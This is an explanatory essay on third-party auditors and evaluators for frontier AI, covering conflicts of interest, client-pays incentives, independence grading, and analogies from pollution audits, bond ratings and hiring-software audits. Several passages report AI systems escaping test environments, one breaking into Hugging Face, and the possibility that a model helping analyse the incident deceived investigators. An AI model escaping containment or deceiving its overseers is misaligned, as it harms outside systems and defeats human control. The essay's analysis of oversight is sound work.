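# Independent intermediaries for AI oversight and the duties that could bind them

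## What an oversight intermediary is and how AI policy came to depend on them

An oversight intermediary is a body that checks an artificial intelligence (AI) developer's systems or practices for people who rely on the result. It is neither the developer nor the regulator. Audit firms, testing laboratories, certification bodies and insurers can all do this work, and they already do it in older industries, where auditors examine company accounts and laboratories test consumer products. In AI, the arrangement began recently, with a few voluntary testing agreements. By late 2026, it was common in proposals for governing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

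### The developer, the public and the checker

Oversight through an intermediary involves three parties. The developer knows how it built its model, what its tests found and which warnings its managers overruled. The public uses the model, or lives with its effects, without seeing any of that. The intermediary is a third party that gets access to the developer's systems and records and tells outsiders what it found. Anyone who acts on those findings without having commissioned them is a relying party. Relying parties can include regulators, investors, insurers, customers and members of the public.

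Suppose a developer called Tarn Labs has a new model, Heron, and a published safety policy. Tarn promises that before each release, its staff will test whether Heron can give real help to someone making a chemical weapon, and that it will hold the release back if that help passes a stated threshold. A hospital group considering buying Heron wants to know whether Tarn keeps this promise.

The hospital has no good way to find out. Tarn keeps the test questions and Heron's answers confidential, with good reason, because together they might amount to part of a recipe. It also has good reason to keep confidential the details of how it guards the model against theft. Even if the hospital had the files, it would need chemists and machine-learning engineers to judge whether the questions were hard enough and whether the testers had really tried. Every customer would have to pay its own experts for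 the same answer. One shared check would cost far less, but no single customer has much reason to fund it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the points about confidentiality and expertise to real developers, and concludes that publishing more information cannot close the gap alone. According to the paper, most outside assessments draw on public information and publicly available products. Readers of these assessments can rarely tell the exact conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. Developers who open their files usually do so under private contracts, and keep considerable influence over timing, scope and publication. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test, insure or certify AI systems, so they have a stake in the market they recommend. This is some reason for caution about their confidence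 that private auditors can fill the gap, but little reason to doubt their description of it.

With an intermediary, the hospital still has to trust someone, but it must now judge the checker instead of Heron. The case for intermediaries depends most on whether outsiders can assess a checker's honesty and skill more easily than they can assess a model, because using one helps only if they can.

### Six kinds of check

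Writers on AI policy use the names of these checks loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for a range of practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. The differences matter to the hospital because each practice supports a different conclusion about Heron.

An *evaluation* tests what a model can or will do. An evaluator might give Heron 200 chemistry tasks with its safeguards switched off and report that it gave usable help on nine of them, without having to judge whether nine is too many.

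An *audit* compares a developer's systems or practices with a stated standard and ends in a signed conclusion. Tarn's auditor could take the published safety policy as the standard, read the test logs, interview the managers who approved the release, and sign a statement on whether Tarn followed the policy. The auditor might also use the evaluator's nine-in-200 result. A clean audit would show the hospital only that Tarn followed its policy, even if that policy was weak.

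*Verification* is narrower and establishes whether a particular claim is true, such as the claim that Tarn ran the chemistry tests before it released Heron. Brundage and colleagues include verification in their definition of frontier AI auditing, which covers checking a developer's claims and comparing its practices with relevant standards, on the basis of "deep, secure access to non-public information". American legislators use the word even more broadly. In several US laws and bills, an "independent verification organisation" is a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers.

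*Certification* is a formal statement that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. If Heron had a certificate, the hospital could skip the audit report, but it would lose details such as how narrowly Heron passed. Tarn may also have changed the model since it was certified. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a system can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them fail.

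*Accreditation* is formal recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. The accreditation body examines the auditor or certifier, not Heron.

*Insurance underwriting* differs from the other kinds because the insurer has its own money at stake. The insurer decides whether to cover Tarn against losses that Heron causes, at what price and on what conditions, and it may inspect Tarn before deciding. It has little reason to investigate harm above the policy's limit, or harm for which nobody could make Tarn pay, because it would not have to cover those losses.

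Two audits of Heron could also differ greatly in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this difference visible. At the lowest, the auditor spends a limited time on a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor monitors continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and judge the top two not yet feasible. So a hospital told only that "an independent auditor has reviewed Heron" would not know how thorough the review was.

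### From voluntary testing to legal mandates

Governments were the first outsiders to get regular access. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to work with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), on research, testing and evaluation. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes these agreements as the first of their kind. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in May 2026 it extended the arrangement to Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the agreements let CAISI evaluate models before public release and again afterwards.

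A government laboratory is not strictly an intermediary, since it belongs to the state, but these agreements helped make it normal for an outsider to handle an unreleased model. More recent events give a reason not to leave the whole job to government. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), staff at the centre, which has since changed its name again, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and this raised concerns about the centre's independence.

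OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) lists other voluntary steps: commitments to the White House, the CAISI evaluations, the European Union's code of practice for AI and a partnership with the United Kingdom. In early August, the White House and the largest developers agreed on another voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) that the government kept its rules private, which annoyed smaller companies. A review under private rules may be useful to the government, but a relying party cannot know what passing it means.

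AI companies have also invited private organisations to check their findings. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI system undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that OpenAI then asked the security firm CrowdStrike and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to validate its findings independently. Outside validation is more credible than a company's word, but OpenAI chose the validators itself and did so after the harm had occurred.

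Legislators meanwhile began to write outside checks into law. The EU's AI Act gives a role to notified bodies, which member states designate to assess certain products. In the United States, laws and bills in Illinois, California, Connecticut and Congress deal with outside assessors of AI developers. Companies also made proposals, which differ on what should happen after a bad result. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, contrasts OpenAI's plan, which would not let the evaluator block a model's deployment, with a plan from Anthropic that is modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration and would give the government that power.

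Demand for outside assessment of AI has grown faster than the methods for doing it. In a September 2026 review of the American proposals, the Center for Democracy and Technology sees advantages in outside assessment, including fewer conflicts of interest than in purely internal review and a wider range of expertise. It also calls assessment an open technical problem. A legal mandate would not resolve it, because assessors would still struggle to build tests that measure what they intend to measure, nobody could foresee all the uses of a model, and experts would still agree little about which risks matter most.

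### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signers: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, is not among them.

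The accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments, as Mascellino recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Its text fills one page, plus signatures, and sets out four layers of control but no dates. The dates came on 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The table combines Mascellino's account of the four commitments with the schedule that Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, took from the White House statement.

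| Layer | Commitment of September 2026 | Schedule of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks; ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
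| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the control teams and from internal and external auditors; ensure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

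All of this is voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later, and both Amodei and Zuckerberg described the accord as a start. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps, or had promised to, and quote Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, who thinks that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks. Still, the promise of an external auditor has a date and is more specific than much of what preceded it.

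Each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards for controls are due, so until the end of January the auditor may have little to audit against beyond the company's existing policies. The companies will also write the standards themselves, since the accord leaves it to them to meet regularly and agree on best practices. Because nobody has set a deadline for finishing an audit, the board committees could hold their first review of compliance without an external report.

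The auditor's job is also not quite clear. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) paraphrases the September text as allowing for an "external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether a company's control and monitoring systems operate as intended. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, has the companies forming an internal team and hiring an external auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model and assessing the people who monitor it are different jobs, and a firm that did both would be assessing its own work. The wording may just be careless, but if Tarn had signed, it could hire a laboratory to run chemistry tests on Heron, or an accountancy firm to read its procedures, and plausibly claim in either case to have kept its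 word.

None of the six companies appears to have named its auditor by 6 December. As reported, the accord calls for an external and independent auditor but defines neither word. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that auditors themselves need rules, partly because a credible market would protect those who do the work properly from rivals who undercut them. Tarn could meet the December deadline by hiring the cheapest firm it could find. Who is independent, skilled and legitimate enough to fill the role, and what would make them do it properly once Tarn had hired them?

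## What it means to be free of conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could bend an intermediary's judgement away from the people it should serve. Suppose Tarn Labs hires an audit firm to examine Heron, and Lind, who will lead the audit and sign its conclusion, owns Tarn shares worth two years of her salary. Lind has a conflict of interest before the audit starts, because a bad finding would cost her money. This is different from bias, which is an actual leaning in her judgement. She might be unbiased and write a harsh report that halves the value of her shares. Another auditor with no stake in Tarn might be badly biased, perhaps because he has disliked AI companies for years.

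Financial auditors distinguish independence in fact, which is freedom from actual bias, from independence in appearance, which is freedom from ties that would make a reasonable observer suspect bias. The hospital group considering buying Heron cannot tell directly whether Lind is biased, but it can find out whether she owns shares. Rules for auditors therefore mostly govern appearance, and they will sometimes exclude an honest person.

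The observer in this test knows the relevant facts. If Lind's pension fund holds a tiny share of Tarn among thousands of other companies, she technically has a stake, but few people who knew its size would worry. A secret payment from Tarn would fail the test even if it were never discovered, because anyone who knew of it would suspect bias.

### The ties an AI auditor can have

Fees are the most familiar source of conflicts of interest. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, and takes no miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These rules remove the reward for a particular answer but not the hope of being hired again, which is the main worry when a company chooses and pays its own inspector.

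Equity creates a stronger conflict of interest than a fixed fee, because an evaluator who holds it gains from anything that makes the developer more valuable, including a clean audit. An evaluator with shares in a rival would have an incentive to report problems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

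An auditor may also sell advice to the developer. If Lind's firm had designed the system that monitors Heron, she would be assessing her colleagues' work, and a harsh report could lose the firm a consulting client. One of the evaluators that Anthropic named in October 2026 is Accenture, whose main business is consulting. That is not a conflict in itself, but it would become one if Accenture advised Anthropic on the controls it assessed, or earned a lot from helping its clients adopt Anthropic's models.

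People keep ties to former employers when they change jobs. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs the AI organisation Guidelight and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. A past job appears on a CV, but an evaluator who hopes to work at Tarn next year can keep that private and still have a reason to be agreeable now.

Family and friendship can create conflicts of interest as much as money can. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of AI agents, has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). METR also works from a shared research centre, Constellation, that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing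 would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

Shared ideology is harder to classify. Many AI evaluators have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Bak-Coleman argues that this money built much of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. An evaluator with these links might be lenient with a developer whose staff share its outlook. It might also exaggerate the danger, since the movement's interest in AI comes largely from fear of catastrophe. People who agree that the tie is a problem may therefore disagree about which way it biases a report.

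A developer also controls access to its models. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts access and "significant free tokens" (free use of the companies' models). After a critical report, a developer might refuse access the next time. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

Finally, an auditor can depend on the developer's technology. If Lind uses Heron to read thousands of Heron's own logs, she may miss whatever Heron is bad at noticing. Rules about money and relationships don't prevent this, because it can happen even if she is honest and has no stake in the result.

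### Grading independence by party, substrate and evidence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) tries to include technical dependence in the definition. It argues that a yes-or-no answer is too crude for audits of AI agents, and grades independence from 0 to 3 on three scales. One scale, *party*, covers who controls the auditor. Another, *evidence*, covers who could have altered or invented the records without anyone noticing.

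| Grade | Party | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer's team reviews its own work | The AI agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line does the review | Logs that the agent cannot alter but the developer can |
| 2 | The developer pays a separate organisation | Records that nobody can alter unnoticed once an outside witness has registered them |
| 3 | Someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access | Records made in secured computing environments that also guard against invention at the start |

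In the paper, *substrate* means the technical components an AI system depends on, such as its underlying model, tools, safety filters and hosting. An auditor that uses the same model as the system it audits scores 0. The grade rises as the two share fewer components, and a human who repeats a check by hand scores 3 for that check. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades.

Suppose Lind has sold her shares and is checking whether Heron, working as an agent, stayed within its permissions. Tarn pays her firm, so party scores 2. She reads the logs with a copy of Heron, so substrate scores 0. Tarn stores the logs and could edit them, so evidence scores 1. The audit scores 0 overall. Switching to an unrelated model would raise substrate to 2, but the overall score would be only 1 because Tarn controls the logs. If an outside witness had also registered a digital fingerprint of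 each log as Heron produced it, evidence and the whole audit would score 2. To score 3, the audit would need, among other things, someone other than Tarn to pay Lind's firm.

Ghanem and Al-Bander support the substrate scale with a model from reliability engineering. Let γ be the probability that a shared component makes every auditor miss a fault, and let q be the probability that each auditor misses it independently when that does not happen. The probability that all of k auditors miss it is

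γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ.

If γ = 0.2 and q = 0.25, one auditor misses 40% of faults and two together miss 25%, but ten still miss slightly more than 20% because they share a blind spot. Suppose one of them is instead paired with a single auditor that also misses 40% but is built on entirely separate components. If their errors are independent, the two together miss only 16% of faults, so adding one different auditor helps more than adding nine copies.

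That last figure is optimistic because, as the paper acknowledges, some faults are hard for everyone to detect. The paper cites a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. In its most striking result, it calculates that a conventional internal audit, using a second agent from the same family and the provider's logs, would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure depends on values the authors chose, including a 90% share of common failures, and does not measure real audits.

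The grades also leave out things that matter to the hospital. The party scale depends mainly on who controls and pays the auditor, so Lind's friendships would barely affect the grade. A genuine record can also be incomplete. In one set of measurements in the paper, 74 readings of web addresses stopped at exactly the instrument's size limit. A perfect evidence grade would show that nobody had tampered with such a record, even though the record covered only the first part of the page. The paper therefore recommends that auditors state separately what each important record covers and what it leaves out.

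### The dispute over METR's investigation

The investigation that followed OpenAI's 2026 security incident at Hugging Face is a hard case for all these definitions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's premises for six days in total to study how the agents had behaved. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. METR took no payment and reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

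Critics pointed first to personal ties. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported the appointment on 9 September, about two weeks after the investigation's findings came out, and said that Christiano had once worked for OpenAI. The foundation also put him on the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. Curi adds that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR, and that critics had singled out some people at METR for their closeness to effective altruism.

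One charge was that an investigator's husband, Christiano, sat on OpenAI's board while the investigator was examining the company. METR replied that he joined the board after the investigation had ended, which answers that charge, and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers.

It does not give the date when OpenAI first approached Christiano, and talks about a position can also be a tie. Nothing in these reports suggests that the marriage affected the findings.

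Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, concentrates on what OpenAI supplied to the investigators: the premises, the datasets, the credits, and a model that had taken part in the incident and helped to analyse it. OpenAI could redact the report, and its comments on "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" led to changes. On their first two visits, the investigators relied on 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and they received the full set on the third. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, puts the OpenAI credits they used at about $400,000 and reports their warning that this reliance could weaken the investigation. By Ottenheimer's account, they also admitted in their report that the model could have deceived them.

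By the definition at the start of this section, METR had conflicts of interest, because it relied on OpenAI for access and some of its staff had close ties to people at AI companies. These conflicts do not establish bias. The investigators published limitations that made their own work look weaker, which counts slightly in their favour, but whether they were independent in fact remains unproven. As for the appearance of independence, an informed observer could reasonably have doubts, even after accepting METR's point about the date of the appointment.

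On the three scales, the investigation's main weakness is its dependence on OpenAI's records and model. METR was a separate organisation and took no fee, but it had no enforceable right of access, so 2 seems a fair grade for party. Evidence gets about 1 because OpenAI controlled the records. Substrate gets 0 for any conclusion that rested on the OpenAI model's reading, and 3 where a person repeated the check by hand. The investigation therefore gets 0 or 1 overall, depending on the conclusion, and would get the same if nobody at METR knew anybody at OpenAI. For someone deciding how far to rely on the findings, the dependence on OpenAI probably matters more than the marriage.

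### Whether anyone competent is free of ties

AI companies and safety officials responded to the criticism of METR by telling Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluate models.

1. Judging a frontier model takes knowledge that people mostly gain at AI companies or in the small community around them.
2. People who gain it there also gain ties, such as shares, friends and the prospect of another job.
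3. Skilled people from elsewhere have other ties. Consultants want developers' business, rival developers compete with them, and government evaluators answer to politicians.
4. Even an outsider with no ties depends on the developer for access as soon as the work begins.
5. So nobody competent to check a frontier developer is free of ties.
6. Someone still has to do the checking, and a rule that no competent person could meet would leave it to incompetent people or to nobody.
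7. "Non-conflicted" must therefore mean that auditors have disclosed their ties, limited them, and offset the ones that remain.

Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models would replace conflicts of interest that come from friendship with ones that come from rivalry. Government testers can also have conflicts of interest. PBS News, for example, reported concern about the US testing centre and the White House.

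The claim about knowledge is weaker, partly because the companies making it would prefer to be checked by people they know. It also concerns individuals, whereas audits are done by teams. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming consortia when one organisation lacks the expertise. A former Tarn engineer could explain Heron's training to a team whose leader had never worked for an AI company, without having a say in the team's conclusion.

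Another problem with the argument is that it doesn't distinguish avoidable ties from unavoidable ones. Lind can sell her shares and refuse a fee that depends on the result, but she can't reasonably be expected to end her marriage, and she can't examine Heron without access to it. Nobody can avoid every tie, but that doesn't justify permitting the avoidable ones. Some ties should therefore be banned outright, and "disclosed, limited and offset" is a sensible standard only for those that remain.

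### Whether disclosure makes advice better

Disclosure is the easiest part of that standard to meet, and there is evidence that it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and received suggestions from advisers who could examine it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. The estimators were told of the second incentive in only some of the cases.

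Advisers with an incentive for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden incentive to push the estimate up suggested about $20, and those whose incentive was disclosed suggested about $24. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but by too little to make up for the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than those who did not know. The researchers proposed that some advisers may have exaggerated to counter the discount they expected, and that some may have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

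The coin-jar experiment differs from a frontier audit in that its advisers had no professional reputation to lose and nobody could punish them. But the estimators' difficulty also applies to audits. A hospital that reads about METR's social ties does not know how much to discount METR's conclusions, and a longer list of ties would not help it decide.

Disclosure can work better when the adviser can end the tie. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. This suggests that disclosure is most useful for ties such as shares and side contracts, which Lind might give up rather than explain to the hospital. For a marriage or a friendship, disclosure may only leave the reader to deal with the conflict.

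### Rules on money, jobs and shares

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships, but they also want standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they examine.

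If a cooling-off period made Lind wait two years after leaving Tarn, much of what she knew about its models would be out of date. A wait before she could join Tarn would not deprive the audit of any knowledge, and would weaken the temptation to please a future employer. Good pay might weaken it too. Ottenheimer mocks METR for advertising a post at $402,048 to $578,583 a year, but an evaluator on that salary has less reason to want a job at a developer.

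The AI Evaluator Forum has its own standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also writes that the standard requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Bak-Coleman further criticizes how it deals with family and friends, the use of future access as leverage, and donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman concludes that the evaluations are "clearly captured", but gaps in the standard are not enough to establish that. The gaps would matter even if every current member of the forum were scrupulous, because a less scrupulous evaluator could exploit them.

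One of Bak-Coleman's invented cases is a good test for any rule on equity. The founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father was also asked to invest in the company. The founder owns no shares while he evaluates the company, but during that time his sister offers him a job with equity to match what he gave up.

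Anthropic's rule that evaluators should hold no equity would not obviously cover him. Apollo Research removes anyone it considers to have a financial interest in an organisation from evaluations of that organisation, which might cover him if "financial interest" includes a job offer. For a lead auditor such as Lind, an effective rule would have to cover her close family's shares as well as her own, and bar her from accepting shares or a job from Tarn for some time after she signs. A blind trust would not be enough, since she would know that it held Tarn shares until the trustee sold them. These demands are stricter than anything one could ask about friendships but easier to meet, and only the person who signs and those who can change the conclusion need to meet them in full. The father's money is harder to deal with, because Lind could own no shares and still work for an organisation whose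 largest donor would lose a fortune if Heron failed.

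## What happens when a company chooses and pays its own inspector

Tarn chose Lind's firm, pays its fees and can hire another firm next year. This is a more ordinary problem for Lind than a father with shares in Tarn would be. The arrangement, called the client-pays model, is standard in financial audit. The six companies that signed the White House accord will also hire their own auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says that under the main American proposals for licensed verification organisations, developers would typically select and pay their verifiers.

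### The incentive as an inequality

Suppose Lind discovers that Tarn skipped some of the chemistry tests it had promised to run on Heron. She can report this and probably lose the client, or leave it out and hope that nobody notices. Let p be the chance that someone catches the omission, L the loss to her firm if that happens (fines, damages, the departure of other clients), and V the value of keeping Tarn as a client. If money were all she cared about, she would report honestly when

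p × L > V.

Say Tarn brings her firm a profit of $1 million a year. The firm expects to keep Tarn for four more years if the report is friendly and to lose it at once if not, so V is $4 million. If exposure would cost the firm $20 million and has a 10% chance, silence costs $2 million on average, less than the $4 million the firm would lose by being honest. The table changes one term at a time.

| Case | p | L | p × L | V | Does honesty pay? |
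|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | $20m | $2m | $4m | No |
| A regulator re-checks more audits | 25% | $20m | $5m | $4m | Yes |
| Exposure costs the firm more | 10% | $50m | $5m | $4m | Yes |
| Tarn must change auditors after one more year | 10% | $20m | $2m | $1m | Yes |

Each of these remedies has limits. If Lind's firm is worth only $30 million, it cannot lose $50 million, so staying silent is profitable again. Forcing Tarn to change auditors does less if Lind's firm hopes to sell Tarn advice afterwards, because V includes that profit too. Raising p is hard because someone has to look at the audit again, notice the omission and show that Lind knew about it. If the chances of those three steps are 50%, 50% and 40%, p is only 10%. An auditor who skips the work altogether also saves the cost of doing it, which makes dishonesty even more attractive.

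Many auditors would report honestly even if it lost them money, but this gives the public limited protection because companies choose their own auditors. Suppose ten audit firms are all honest but differ in strictness. Companies that want a clean report will tend to hire the lenient firms, which will grow while the strict ones shrink. The average report will become more lenient even though every firm reports what it believes.

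### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The most direct test of this reasoning comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, it has required many of its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and send the readings to the state regulator. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

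Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. The other half carried on as before. For the plants in the new system, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
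- They paid auditors from a central pool at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

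Near the end, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors or using the results against them. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found that 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

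In the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting remained. Auditors still put 39% of the particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

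The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at those in the old one. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the dirtiest plants had more reason to fear an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against plants that exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of those against plants less than 50% over it.

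Random assignment and pooled payment reduced V, back-checks raised p, and accuracy pay made false readings cost auditors money. The higher fee may also have given auditors more to lose. The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. If nobody checked their readings, auditors could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Back-checks would be weaker if plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

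There is a little evidence on paying auditors for accuracy. When this pay began, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, after falling through the first year. The researchers had not randomised that change, so something else at the same time could have contributed. They also warn that the gains might shrink over time if, for example, back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

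### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Bond ratings offer evidence on the payment part of this arrangement. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and a better rating lets the borrower pay less interest. Until July 1974, Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, a change its rival Moody's had made four years earlier.

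*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances would not explain why S&P caught up, because Moody's had rated the same bonds throughout.

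The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds likely to bring higher fees or bonds with weaker credit, whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. S&P could have changed its methods in 1974 for some other reason, but a general change of method would probably not have favoured just those bonds.

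Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh before. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that payment by issuers gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even in the financial crisis of 2008–2009, higher-rated mortgage securities defaulted less often than lower-rated ones. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but it doesn't rule out inflation, because the order would be the same if every rating were one grade too generous. An investor can choose between two bonds using their order alone, but a hospital deciding whether to use Heron needs to know whether it is safe enough.

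### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City applied the client-pays model to algorithms in July 2023, when Local Law 144 took effect. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check the tools each year for differences by race and sex, and publish a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

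For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for the audits of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must also give applicants. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 267 of these employers had open jobs in the city at the time, and the students found 14 audits and 12 notices among them.

These figures do not show that the rest broke the law. An employer decides for itself whether its software influences hiring enough to fall under the law, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They also point out that an employer might commission an audit, dislike the result and keep it private. Fines for a single continuing violation could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a published audit could help someone bring a discrimination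 case that costs the employer far more. The public may therefore see mostly favorable audits even if every auditor is honest.

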